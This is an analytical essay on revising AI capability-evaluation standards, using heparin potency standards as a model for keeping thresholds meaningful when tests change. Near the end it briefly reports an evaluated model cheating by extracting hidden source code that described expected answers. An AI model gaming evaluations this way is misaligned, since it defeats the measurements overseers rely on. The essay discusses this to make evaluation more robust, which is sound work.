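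A change that flips a verdict is substantive, but a change can also be substantive without flipping any. If every model so far has scored below 30%, raising the limit from 50% to 60% flips no verdicts but still loosens the standard. Drafters therefore also need to check whether any possible result would pass under one version and fail under the other. They can check an edit to the threshold by reading the two texts, but for a change to the tests they have to compare scores. A shift in scores larger than the normal variation between runs should count as substantive unless they adjust the threshold to compensate.

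If a model solves about half of 200 tasks and the results on different tasks are independent, that variation can give scores from identical runs a standard deviation of up to 3.5 percentage points. Averaging six runs reduces it to about 1.4 points. Drafters should rerun the old version alongside the new one, or they may blame the amendment for a flip that happened by chance.

Based on these checks, the version number can have three parts. The first part goes up for a substantive change, the second for a change to the tests that passes both checks, and the third for edits that touch neither the tests nor the criteria. The next table applies this scheme to four edits to version 1.0.0 of the invented standard. For the last edit, suppose the standard also has a written threshold that requires safeguards for a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack "on its own".

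| Edit | Amount of text changed | Effect on past verdicts | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in the introduction | 40 words | None | 1.0.1 |
| Corrected answer key | 12 entries | One model rises from 95 solved tasks to 101 and now needs safeguards | 2.0.0 |
| Token budget raised from 1 million to 5 million per task | One number | One model rises from 90 solved tasks to 104 and now needs safeguards | 2.0.0 |
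| "On its own" becomes "without expert help" | Three words | One model that succeeded with a novice's help now needs safeguards | 2.0.0 |

Only the largest edit leaves the standard's meaning unchanged. Correcting even a typo in a task's instructions counts as a change to the test, because the model reads those instructions.

Drafters can check the answer key by rescoring stored answers. In a programming suite, however, the key is usually a set of scoring scripts, and some suites let the model run these scripts while it works. If a faulty script rejected a correct solution, the model may have then changed the solution and broken it, so those tasks need to be run again.

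When the token budget changes, it makes sense to test the models just below the threshold first, since a single changed result is enough to classify the change. The new budget also has to apply to every model from then on. Otherwise a developer could keep the old budget for a model that would cross the threshold with more compute.

The reworded threshold has no score to recalculate, so several reviewers can judge the same case files under both wordings, without knowing which is new. Some should judge the same wording twice, to measure how inconsistent their verdicts are. If no past case is close to the threshold, the drafters can write some that are. This check is especially useful when the version number makes the change look minor, as when Anthropic altered thresholds in version 2.1 of its safety policy.

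A correction that flips verdicts is substantive under the verdict-flip rule, but it can still be issued quickly. If an answer key is wrong, waiting out a 90-day comment period means 90 more days of wrong verdicts. The drafters can instead issue the corrected key at once as version 2.0.0, publish a list of the verdicts that flipped and take comments afterwards.

USP's fast routes are a poor guide to which changes should move quickly, because they mostly guard against unannounced tightening. A compliance bulletin may relax a limit but may not make an approved manufacturer noncompliant. USP can also alter a proposal after the comment period without publishing it again, provided that the changes add no requirement and make none stricter. Medicines have a separate check on loosening. When a company wants a monograph changed to fit its new drug, FDA staff assess the product's risks and safety,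 and USP posts the revision only after the drug is approved. An AI company that amends its own framework often has no outside body to make that check. The fast route for an AI safety standard should therefore be open to changes that can only add safeguards, and a change that removes safeguards from any model should wait for comments.

This numbering also makes references safer. If a law or contract cites "version 2" of a standard, corrections numbered 2.0.1 or 2.1.0 will apply automatically. A change that flips a verdict becomes version 3, which doesn't affect the law or contract until someone updates the reference.

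## Keeping a limit's meaning when the measurement changes: pharmacopoeia practice

When drafters replace a test, they must also work out the equivalent limit for the new one. Makers of biological medicines have dealt with this problem for decades. Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, comes from pig intestines and is a mixture of similar molecules of different sizes, so its weight is a poor guide to its strength. Laboratories measure its activity against a reference batch with a known number of units. A rule that heparin must have at least 180 units per milligram therefore sets its minimum strength relative to that batch.

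That rule's meaning can change even if nobody edits the number. The reference batch eventually runs out, and its replacement may be slightly stronger or weaker than everyone thinks. Scientists may also adopt a better method of measuring activity that gives a different result for the same sample.

### How the World Health Organization replaces a reference batch

The World Health Organization (WHO) is responsible for international standards, the reference batches that laboratories around the world share. It gives most of them a value in International Units (IU). Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC) supplies over 95% of the standards. The first standard for a substance gets an arbitrary number of units, and every later one has to match it.

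To replace a standard, the producer prepares a candidate batch, fills it into small sealed containers called ampoules, and often freeze-dries it so that it keeps. The batch has to be uniform and large enough to last for many years. Laboratories in several countries then measure the candidate directly against the old standard. They use a wide range of methods, because a single value can't work for everyone if the batch looks stronger than the old standard by one method and weaker by another. For the fourth international heparin standard, 22 laboratories ran 248 assays, and the average potency estimates differed by less than 5%.

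The organisers combine the results into a consensus value, and a WHO expert committee decides whether to adopt the batch. Suppose the old ampoule holds 2,000 IU and the laboratories find that the new one has 1.06 times its activity. The new ampoule gets a value of 2,120 IU, which keeps the unit the same size, so a drug that measured 5,000 IU against the old standard should still measure about that against the new one. The fourth heparin standard held 1,780 IU, the fifth held 2,031 and the sixth holds 2,145, according to *Approaches to Assure Similarity between Pharmaceutical Heparins from Two Different Manufacturers*. Raising the invented programming standard's limit from 50% to 62.5% after 40 tasks disappeared was the same kind of correction.

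But the match is never perfect. Once WHO adopts the new batch, its contents define the unit. NIBSC acknowledges that the new unit is not formally traceable to the first standard, and assigns it no measurement uncertainty. If the consensus value was 2% too high, later users will not see an error, because that value is now correct by definition. Several such errors in the same direction would add up.

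One advantage of this system is that a batch can last for decades. A reference for thyroid antibody tests had been in use since 1970 and needed replacing only because stocks had run out (WHO, 2024). The procedure has also been stable. WHO (2026) replaced its 2004 guidance in May, but WHO's *Providing International biological reference standards* still describes a study across many laboratories followed by the expert committee's recommendation.

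### How the heparin unit changed in 2009

USP had to change heparin's reference batch and its potency test together, after contaminated heparin passed the old test.

In early January 2008, US health agencies received reports of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients and traced the reactions to heparin from Baxter, which supplied about half the US market. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives the timeline. Baxter recalled nine lots on 17 January. On 29 February it recalled the rest of its heparin vials, once FDA was sure the other large supplier could cover the shortfall. On 17 March, FDA identified the contaminant as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, which chemists can make from a cheap arthritis remedy. FDA believed someone had added it to save money, but never found the source. Baxter's supplier later detected the contaminant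 in heparin dating back to 2006.

FDA's *Information on Adverse Event Reports and Heparin* lists 246 deaths reported after heparin use from January 2007 to May 2008. Allergic symptoms or low blood pressure were mentioned in 149 of these reports, compared with three of the 55 reports for 2006. But nearly all the reports reached FDA in 2008, when publicity may have encouraged people to file them. Most also lacked enough clinical detail to judge whether heparin had contributed to the death, and GAO notes that FDA could not link any particular death to contaminated heparin.

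The official potency test measured how long a sample delayed clotting in sheep plasma. Contaminated batches could pass because the contaminant also inhibits clotting, though through a different plasma protein (USP scientists in Pharmaceutical Technology's *Inside USP*, 2009).

USP responded in two stages. On 18 June 2008 it added two identity tests, which took effect the same day. One used nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which distinguishes molecules by their response to a magnetic field, and the other used capillary electrophoresis, which separates them in an electric field. USP's *Heparin Monograph Revision* (2008) confirms that manufacturers still had to use the sheep plasma test and its existing reference batch. USP dealt with the emergency without changing the unit, which gave it more than a year to prepare the larger revision, which took effect on 1 October 2009, two months later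 than planned.

| | Before October 2009 | From 1 October 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Potency test | Clotting time in sheep plasma | Inhibition of one clotting enzyme, using purified reagents |
| Unit | Set by USP's own reference batch | Matched to the International Unit |
| Minimum strength | 140 units per mg | 180 units per mg |
| Identity tests | NMR and electrophoresis | Broader NMR test, chromatography, and a ratio of two anticlotting activities between 0.9 and 1.1 |
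| Permitted range around the labelled strength | 90% to 110% | 90% to 110% |

The American unit had differed from the international one because each depended on its own reference batch. USP's older text, *Heparin Sodium*, noted that the two units could be independent. To align them, USP calibrated its new reference against the international standard. A single study, WHO's *An international collaborative study to value assign the 6th international standard* (2009), set the values of the new international and American batches. According to USP's *Heparin Stage 2 Web Meeting #1* (2008), USP also planned to measure its future batches against both the international standard and its own, which should keep the units from diverging again.

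The new unit was about 10% weaker. USP could have chosen a value for the new batch that preserved the old American unit, much as WHO does when it replaces a standard, but American doses would still have differed from those elsewhere. Once two units have diverged, a standards body can keep its own unit constant over time or make it agree with the other, but it can't do both.

#### The dose arithmetic

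If a new unit is 90% as strong as the old one, a dose of 5,000 new units has the effect of 5,000 × 0.9 = 4,500 old units. Matching the old dose takes 5,000 ÷ 0.9, or about 5,556 new units. That is an increase of about 11%, slightly more than the 10% drop in the unit's strength.

The old minimum strength of 140 units per milligram equals about 156 new units under the same conversion. About 16 units of the 40-unit rise to 180 therefore come from the change of unit, and only the other 24 make the requirement stricter. Measured in the same unit, the minimum rose by about 16%, not the 29% implied by the printed numbers. These figures are approximate because the potency test also changed.

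The permitted range around the label moved in the other direction, although its wording stayed the same. USP's *Heparin Sodium Injection*, which postdates the change, has the same 90% to 110% range as the older text for heparin sodium. For a vial labelled 5,000 units, that range is 4,500 to 5,500 units, but in new units this equals only 4,050 to 4,950 old units.

#### Labels and warnings

USP decided on the change and announced it, so this was not drift. But a doctor who missed the announcement could not have learned of the change from the stated strength, which labels still gave in "USP Heparin Units". FDA's *Question and Answers about Changes to the USP Heparin Monograph* explains how to tell the new product from the old. APP printed an "N" after the expiry date, B. Braun printed it after the lot number, and Baxter before the lot number. Hospira relied on the first two digits of the lot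 number, but FDA's documents give different ranges for the new product. The question-and-answer page lists numbers above 82, while FDA (2010) lists 82 or higher. In Canada, where the switch came a few months later, Sandoz used a much clearer mark. According to the Government of Canada, it printed "New USP Standard" on its boxes.

The marks mattered because FDA expected pharmacies to hold both kinds for about three years. It suggested storing them separately and using up the old stock first.

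FDA did not tell doctors to raise every dose by 11%. Patients respond very differently to the same amount of heparin, so doctors already measure how fast each patient's blood clots and adjust the dose to match. In most cases that adjustment would also correct for the weaker unit. FDA was more concerned about situations where doctors have little time to measure and adjust, such as a single large injection before a heart procedure. It also advised particular care with children on heart-lung support, adults and children undergoing bypass surgery, and patients with life-threatening clots.

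Some of the preparation for the change came late. FDA warned of the 10% drop in October 2009, but published the animal and human plasma studies that confirmed it only in April 2010. The October 2009 instalment of Pharmaceutical Technology's *Inside USP* reported manufacturers' complaint that USP had not released the new potency reference until late July, after the comment period. Companies therefore had to comment on a minimum of 180 units without being able to measure their own heparin in those units.

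### Showing that two methods are equivalent

Replacing a method is harder than replacing a batch, because the new method may respond to different properties of the sample. When the European Pharmacopoeia proposed its own move away from sheep plasma, scientists recalibrated its reference for the new methods and manufacturers assessed how the recalibration would affect them, according to Pharmeuropa's *Assay of Heparin*. Such a comparison needs a rule for how closely the results must agree.

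The usual approach is an equivalence test. The laboratory first sets a tolerance, the largest average difference it is prepared to ignore. The tolerance should be based on the consequences of an error. For instance, if a 10% drop in strength could harm a surgical patient, a tolerance of 5% might be reasonable. The laboratory has to set the tolerance before seeing any results, or it could pick one that the results happen to meet.

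It then splits each sample in two and measures one half by each method. Because both methods measure the same material, differences between samples don't obscure the difference between methods. With *n* samples, an average difference *d* and a standard deviation *s* of the differences, the confidence interval is

*d* ± *t* × *s* / √*n*

where *t* is a multiplier that depends on the number of samples and the confidence level. Laboratories normally use a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% chance of error at each end. The methods are equivalent if the whole interval falls inside the tolerance.

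Many people instead run an ordinary significance test and conclude that two methods agree if it finds "no significant difference". That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a laboratory sets a tolerance of ±5% and runs a study with six samples, then another with 100.

| | 6 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | −4% | −1.5% |
| Standard deviation of the differences | 6% | 6% |
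| Ordinary significance test | Not significant (p = 0.16) | Significant (p = 0.01) |
| 90% confidence interval | −8.9% to +0.9% | −2.5% to −0.5% |
| Equivalent within 5%? | Not shown | Yes |

The small study found no significant difference because it had too few samples to detect one. Its results are compatible with a drop of nearly 9%, almost as large as the change in the heparin unit. The larger study detected a difference too small to matter. Accepting a new method on the basis of "no significant difference" would therefore give laboratories a reason to test as few samples as possible.

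Even a proper equivalence test can mislead if the samples are badly chosen. A method that reads too high for weak samples and too low for strong ones may have an average difference of zero, so the samples should cover the full range, with plenty near the limit. They should also include some that the old method is known to get wrong, which the laboratory has to analyse separately. The sheep plasma test and its replacement might agree closely on pure heparin, but USP wanted the new test because it would give a different result for contaminated heparin. Requiring the two tests to agree on every sample would have preserved the old test's failure to detect contamination.

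It is hard to say how well USP's own revision meets these criteria. USP set the new limits using data from many commercial batches, but it generally does not publish its validation work.

Sometimes two methods measure such different things that no single unit suits both. The traditional test of rabies vaccine checks whether it protects mice, while newer laboratory tests measure the amount of a viral protein. Slides published by IABS, an association for biological standardisation, show that both kinds of test use the same WHO reference batch but different units. The slides recommend studying how the two results relate rather than forcing them to be equivalent.

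### Applying this to AI tests

Much of this practice carries over to AI evaluation standards. Before retiring an old test suite, maintainers can run it and the new version on the same models, using a tolerance they have already published. If they also want a stricter limit, they can list the conversion and the tightening separately, as in the heparin calculation. Developers should be able to try the new suite during the comment period, or at least a representative sample if full access would leak the questions. Each reported score should include the suite version in a common format, so that readers don't have to learn a different code for each company.

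A fixed AI threshold needs a tighter tolerance than most heparin doses. Doctors could correct for a weaker unit while treating each patient, but nobody makes a similar correction after a score of 49% exempts a model from safeguards. The nearest medical parallel is the single large heparin injection given before a heart procedure.

The main difference is that an AI standard has nothing as durable as a batch of freeze-dried powder. NIBSC stores its standards at controlled temperatures and monitors their stability, and they have no expiry date. Opening one ampoule does not affect the others. Once a test question leaks, however, later models may score higher without being more capable, while the scores of older models stay the same. Heparin's potency test does not have this problem, although the contamination showed that a supplier can sell another substance that passes it.

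Developers can also withdraw the models used for comparison. The closest thing to a reference batch is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. Maintainers could store several of these, along with the exact scaffold and token budget, and rerun them after every amendment. A change in their scores would show that the tasks or the testing software had changed. But rerunning them would not show whether tasks had leaked into the training data of newer models. And if all the stored models score far below the threshold, they are a poor guide to how scores near it should be converted.

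Small samples are another obstacle. A heparin laboratory with an inconclusive result can usually obtain more batches, but an AI evaluator may have only a handful of models near the threshold. Several may come from the same developer and share much of their training, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. The resulting interval will often be too wide to show equivalence. The cautious choice is then to keep both suites in force for a while and require safeguards if a model crosses the limit on either one.

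That also makes sense when the new suite measures something different, as with rabies vaccine. If drafters replace short programming tasks with complete simulated cyberattacks, a converted score may mean little. They would do better to set a new limit from the risk claim.

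## Linking a new AI test suite to the old one

Linking means estimating which score on a new test suite corresponds to a given score on the old one. Exam boards do this routinely, because this year's paper may be harder than last year's and candidates shouldn't need more skill for the same grade. Drafters of an AI evaluation standard similarly want to keep the limit at the same level of capability after the tests change. They can run the same models on both suites, keep some tasks in both, or fit a statistical model to results from many partly overlapping tests. Each method needs less new testing than the one before but relies on stronger assumptions.

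### Running the same models on both suites

The most reliable method is to run a group of reference models on both suites under the same conditions. Because the models are the same, any overall difference in scores comes from the suites. Linear linking then treats two scores as equivalent if they are the same number of standard deviations from the reference models' average:

y = m_new + (s_new / s_old) × (x − m_old)

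Here x is a score on the old suite and y is its equivalent on the new one. The reference models' scores have averages m_old and m_new and standard deviations s_old and s_new.

Suppose the reference models average 40% on the old suite, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and 25% on the new suite, with a standard deviation of 15. The old limit of 50% is 10 points above average, or half a standard deviation. Half a standard deviation on the new suite is 7.5 points, so the equivalent limit is 32.5%.

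If the drafters left the limit at 50%, a model would require safeguards only if it scored at least 25 points, or 1.67 standard deviations, above the new average. That corresponds to about 73% on the old suite, so models scoring between 50% and 73% on it would no longer require safeguards, even though the stated limit had not changed.

Ordinary regression, which predicts a model's new score from its old one, is unsuitable for this conversion because it pulls predictions towards the average when the two suites aren't perfectly correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, regression converts the old limit of 50% to 31%. Converting 31% back by regression gives about 46%, so the limit would fall by four points without any new evidence. Converting the limit both ways by linear linking returns it to 50%.

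The result also depends on how many reference models there are. If their scores are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of the converted limit is approximately

s_new × √[(1 − r)(2 + (1 + r)z²) / n]

where r is the correlation between the suites, n is the number of models, and z is the distance of the old limit from the old average in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, the example gives these 95% margins:

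| Reference models | Old limit of 50% (converts to 32.5%) | Old limit of 80% (converts to 55%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±6.5 points | ±13 points |
| 10 | ±4.6 points | ±9.1 points |
| 40 | ±2.3 points | ±4.6 points |

The margins are twice as wide at the higher limit because few reference models score near it. They would also be wider if several models came from the same developer.

With ten models, the equivalent of the old limit could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 37%. A limit of 28% is unlikely to loosen the standard. But it corresponds to about 44% on the old suite, so the drafters should announce it as a deliberate tightening.

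### How METR's estimates moved

METR measures time horizons by how long tasks take human experts, a unit that isn't tied to any one suite. In principle, its evaluators can add a task, record how long experts need for it, and compare new results with old ones without linking the suites. But when METR moved from its first suite to version 1.1, the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose.

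The revision increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because task descriptions were confusing, scoring had errors, or models could easily cheat. These are the 50% time horizons, in minutes, of seven models with published estimates on both suites:

| Model | First suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
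| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Suppose a standard had required safeguards at a time horizon of four hours on the first suite. Applying the linear formula to the logarithms of these seven pairs gives a new limit of about 5.9 hours on version 1.1. Logarithms make sense because time horizons grow by multiplication. Leaving the limit at four hours would have tightened the standard, since four hours on version 1.1 corresponds to only about three on the first suite. Leaving a ten-minute limit unchanged would have loosened the standard, since ten minutes on version 1.1 corresponds to about 15 on the first suite.

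Seven models are too few to settle the exact figure. The fitted line predicts 446 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on version 1.1, but the model's actual estimate was 320 minutes. Interpolating between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the two models on either side of the four-hour limit, gives 4.8 hours rather than 5.9.

Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. But METR notes that those intervals show how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks. A change within the intervals could therefore still be a real effect of the revision. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it attributes to not having a rigid rule for selecting them.

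METR also switched its testing software from its own Vivaria to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework. To separate the effect of this change from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. For o3, the software change lowered the estimate from 94 minutes to 78, and the new tasks then raised it to about 120. Comparing only the first and last figures would have hidden the drop. But on the new tasks, o3's estimates with the two programs were 116 and 119 minutes, so the apparent effect of the software depended on which tasks METR used, or was partly noise. Distinguishing between these explanations requires several runs of each combination of software and tasks.

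METR could not rerun every old model on the new suite, because some were no longer available and others needed a different scaffold. It ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before their developer withdrew them. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it used estimates from the first suite to extend the trend back to 2019. After the revision, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Combining old and new results in one trend can therefore hide a change in the recent period, which matters most for current models.

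Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update extended the range much further. According to Newsroom America, it added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Older models are of little use for linking the longest of these tasks to the old suite. Models with time horizons of ten minutes and one hour would both fail nearly all of them, so their scores could not show how the two sets correspond. The reference models have to solve some, but not all, of the tasks in each set.

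The human time for a task also depends on how evaluators measure it. METR averages only the times of people who completed the task. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, time horizons rose by 28 to 47%. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that METR thought would take at least eight hours, but METR had human completion times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. A standard with a limit in hours should therefore specify how to time the tasks, because a new method could move every model relative to the limit.

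### Keeping shared tasks in both suites

If the old reference models are no longer available, drafters can keep a set of unchanged tasks, called anchor tasks, in both suites. Older models take the old suite and newer models take the new one, so both groups take the anchor tasks. The difference between the two groups' anchor scores shows how much more capable the newer group is, and the rest of the difference in their suite scores comes from the suites.

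Suppose the two groups have these averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor tasks | 50% (25) | 75% (20) |
| Old suite | 40% (20) | Not run |
| New suite | Not run | 42.5% (16) |

The old limit of 50% is half a standard deviation above the older models' average, which corresponds to 62.5% on the anchors. For the newer models, 62.5% on the anchors is 0.625 standard deviations below average. The same distance below average on the new suite gives 42.5 − 0.625 × 16 = 32.5%, the same limit as before.

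This method works only if the anchors are as hard for the newer models as they were for the older ones. If leaked answers raised the newer models' anchor average from 75% to 85%, the calculation would give a limit of 24.5%. The newer models would look more capable than they are, so the new suite would look harder than it is, and the standard would tighten. Anchors can also become harder, for instance if a programming task downloads software that no longer exists. If that lowered the newer models' anchor average to 65%, the limit would rise to 40.5% and the standard would loosen.

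Drafters can look for such anchors by comparing how each one's success rate changed between the two groups. If most rose by about 25 points and one rose by 60, the answer to that one may have leaked. This check can't detect a leak that affected all the anchors equally, so at least some of them should be tasks that nobody outside the evaluation team has seen. The anchors should also resemble the whole suite in subject and difficulty, because twenty short tasks are a poor guide to the difficulty of projects that take several days.

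METR's revision left 102 of the original 170 tasks unchanged. These tasks would make a large set of anchors, and results on them could help estimate how models that METR did not rerun would perform on the new suite. A smaller set would make the link less certain, because one unusual task could shift the anchor average by several points.

### Item response theory

Item response theory estimates the capability of models and the difficulty of tests at the same time. Educational researchers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams. In its two-parameter form, the expected score of a model on a test is

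P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty, both on the same scale, and e is about 2.718. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope a determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. In educational testing, P is usually the chance of answering one question correctly, but researchers can also use the curve for a model's score on a whole benchmark.

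The Epoch Capabilities Index does the latter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. To convert a limit from one to the other, drafters first find the capability it implies, C = D + ln(P / (1 − P)) / a, and then put that capability into the other benchmark's curve:

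| Limit on WeirdML | Capability it implies | Equivalent on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 140.3 | 26% |
| 50% | 145.4 | 50% |
| 60% | 150.5 | 74% |
| 80% | 162.7 | 97% |

The last row shows why a limit near the top of a suite's score range is hard to convert accurately. At 97%, one or two points represent a large difference in capability, and a few faulty tasks could make the limit unreachable.

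The advantage of item response theory is that no model has to take every test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. But the old and new tests still need some models in common. If one group of models takes only the old tests and another takes only the new ones, researchers can't use the formula to tell whether the second group is more capable or its tests are easier.

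The scale also needs fixed points. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling both while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to them.

Epoch AI fixes the scores of only two models as reference points and estimates everything else together. Its *FAQ* explains that a new result can therefore shift the score of a model that nobody has retested. The two reference points may also change in future. If a standard required safeguards at a score of 155, a model could cross that threshold because testers had added a benchmark for other models. To prevent this, a standard can cite a dated version of the index and keep the difficulties and slopes of the old tests fixed when it adds new ones.

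The index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains how the index handles a revision of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version's easier tiers, so it rescales those scores with 57% as the maximum. A raw score of 40% becomes about 70%. The index treats the old and new versions as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty. If a model has been tested on both, the index uses only the newer score.

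When a model has scores on both versions of a benchmark, using only the newer score avoids counting nearly the same test twice. But it also discards the best evidence of how the versions compare, so the link between them depends on results from other benchmarks. That may be fine for a general index, but a safety standard that replaces one version with the other should compare them directly, using models tested on both.

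A link between test suites can also rest on too few results to be usable. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for an internal index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. According to *Epoch AI*, an online summary of the organisation's work, few results connect the internal data to the public data, so scores on Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's aren't directly comparable. A threshold set on one can't be applied to the other, even though both use the same formula.

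### Starting a new scale

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* defines version 5 of its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine evaluations, with no conversion to the previous scale. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced this version in October, it also launched a separate Progress Index to track models over time on one continuous scale. With the Progress Index covering long-term comparisons, the main index can change freely, as long as nobody compares its scores across versions.

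Evaluations that stayed in the index make up only 35% of the weight in version 5, reworked evaluations another 35%, and new ones the remaining 30%. The best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. A fixed limit on the index would therefore have affected the two groups of models differently before and after the change.

When maintainers remove easy questions from a test, the equivalent limit can drop sharply. Artificial Analysis reworked CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, by dropping the 30 of its 70 questions that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts. Suppose a standard had a limit of 50% on the full set, or 35 questions. A model that solves all 30 dropped questions needs only five of the remaining 40 to reach that limit, so the equivalent limit on the reduced set is 12.5%. If the limit stayed at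 50%, the model would need 20 of the 40, which corresponds to 71% of the full set.

The conversion differs for weaker models. A model that solves only 20 of the dropped questions would need to solve 15 of the 40 harder questions that remain, or 37.5%, to reach the old limit. So no single limit on the harder questions reproduces every old verdict.

An average change can hide differences between models. After Artificial Analysis removed, added and corrected questions in its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, scores fell by an average of 2 points, but the median change was only 0.6 points. The scores of a minority of models must have changed much more than the rest. A verdict depends on one particular model's score, so drafters who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that the revision was harmless.

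### Testing the assumptions

A link is least reliable for models outside the range of the reference models. This is a problem for safety standards, because the next model is usually more capable than any reference model. In the example at the start of this section, a linear link based on models that scored between 20% and 60% on the old suite supports a limit of 50% but provides little support for a limit of 80%. A linear link can also predict impossible scores, such as a new-suite score below zero.

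Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Most of the scores are on the flat lower part of the curve, where a large difference in capability hardly changes the score. Drafters who used such an estimate to convert a limit would underestimate the score of a model at the old threshold and set the new limit too low. This error makes the standard stricter, but correcting it later would look like a relaxation. The drafters should therefore mark the limit as provisional and state how many models must score in the middle of the range before they recalculate it.

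Leaked tests can distort the distances between models on a scale without changing the models' order. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated the quality of AI models from their benchmark scores to measure how quickly the price of a given quality was falling. The main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points a year, which means that prices roughly halve each year. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination moved this estimate by 0.49 log points a year, but it hardly affected the ranking of the models, which had a correlation of 0.998 with the original.

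This matters for linking because a threshold depends on those distances. If the ranking is the same with and without the tasks affected by a leak, that is enough to treat the leak as harmless for a leaderboard. Drafters of a standard should also recalculate the converted limit without those tasks and see how far it moves.

Differences in elicitation can be just as misleading. Suppose the reference models' archived scores on the old suite come from tests with a weak scaffold. The drafters then run the same models on the new suite with a better scaffold, which raises their average from 25% to 30%. The formula now gives a limit of 37.5% instead of 32.5%, although the new tasks are no easier. A model that would just reach 50% on the old suite with the better scaffold would score about 32.5% on the new one, too low to trigger safeguards.

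Scores also depend on how much computing effort a model uses. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest. That 23-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between Opus 5.5 and the best open-weight models then available. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the difference between the lowest and highest settings grew from 10 points in version 4.3 to 20 in version 5. Drafters therefore have to link complete test procedures, including the effort setting, not just sets of tasks.

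Using the same software for every model does not guarantee equal elicitation. METR chooses a scaffold for each model by trying it on a small set of development tasks, and uses separate tasks for the final measurement. Choosing a scaffold for each model is more likely to bring out its best performance, but the choice has to follow the same rules for old and new models. Otherwise evaluators may spend two weeks improving a new model's results and then compare them with a single quick run of an old one.

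New models may also behave in ways that the old scoring rules don't cover. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. A link based on models that rarely cheat doesn't establish whether these runs should count as failures, successes or missing data, so the standard has to specify one rule for both suites.

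The hardest assumption to satisfy is that both suites measure the same ability. Ho and colleagues describe each model with a single number, but found that this worked poorly for some models. On SWE-bench Verified, their method predicted too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A link between these benchmarks would therefore differ depending on which company's models the drafters used to calculate it.

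Even tests with similar formats can rank models differently. In Artificial Analysis's results, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the top score, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer's command line. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research in the same kind of environment, Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra led with 63%. No link based on overall scores could have predicted that difference.

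Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ in difficulty for AI models. METR reports, for example, that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A replacement suite with the same distribution of task lengths could therefore produce quite different scores. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalyzed METR's data using item response theory, recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks.

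Drafters can test for this by calculating the converted limit separately for each developer's models. If the limit is 30% for Anthropic's models, 33% for OpenAI's and 48% for open-weight models, an average would be misleading. They can also leave out one model at a time, predict its score on the new suite from the other models' results, and compare the prediction with the actual score. Errors near the limit matter most, so a good average fit across the range is not enough.

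### When to refuse a link and set a new threshold

Drafters should not link two suites when the converted limit would be too uncertain to give reliable verdicts, or when the old limit isn't worth preserving. If the old limit was always a poor measure of the risk, even an exact conversion would carry the mistake into the new version.

The correlation r between scores on the two suites is a useful first check. Knowing a model's old score leaves √(1 − r²) of the spread in its new score unexplained, which is about half when r is 0.87. Below that correlation, the old score predicts the new one so poorly that it would be hard to defend calling the two limits equivalent. A higher correlation is not sufficient, because it may reflect the difference between very weak and very strong models even if models near the limit rank differently on the two suites.

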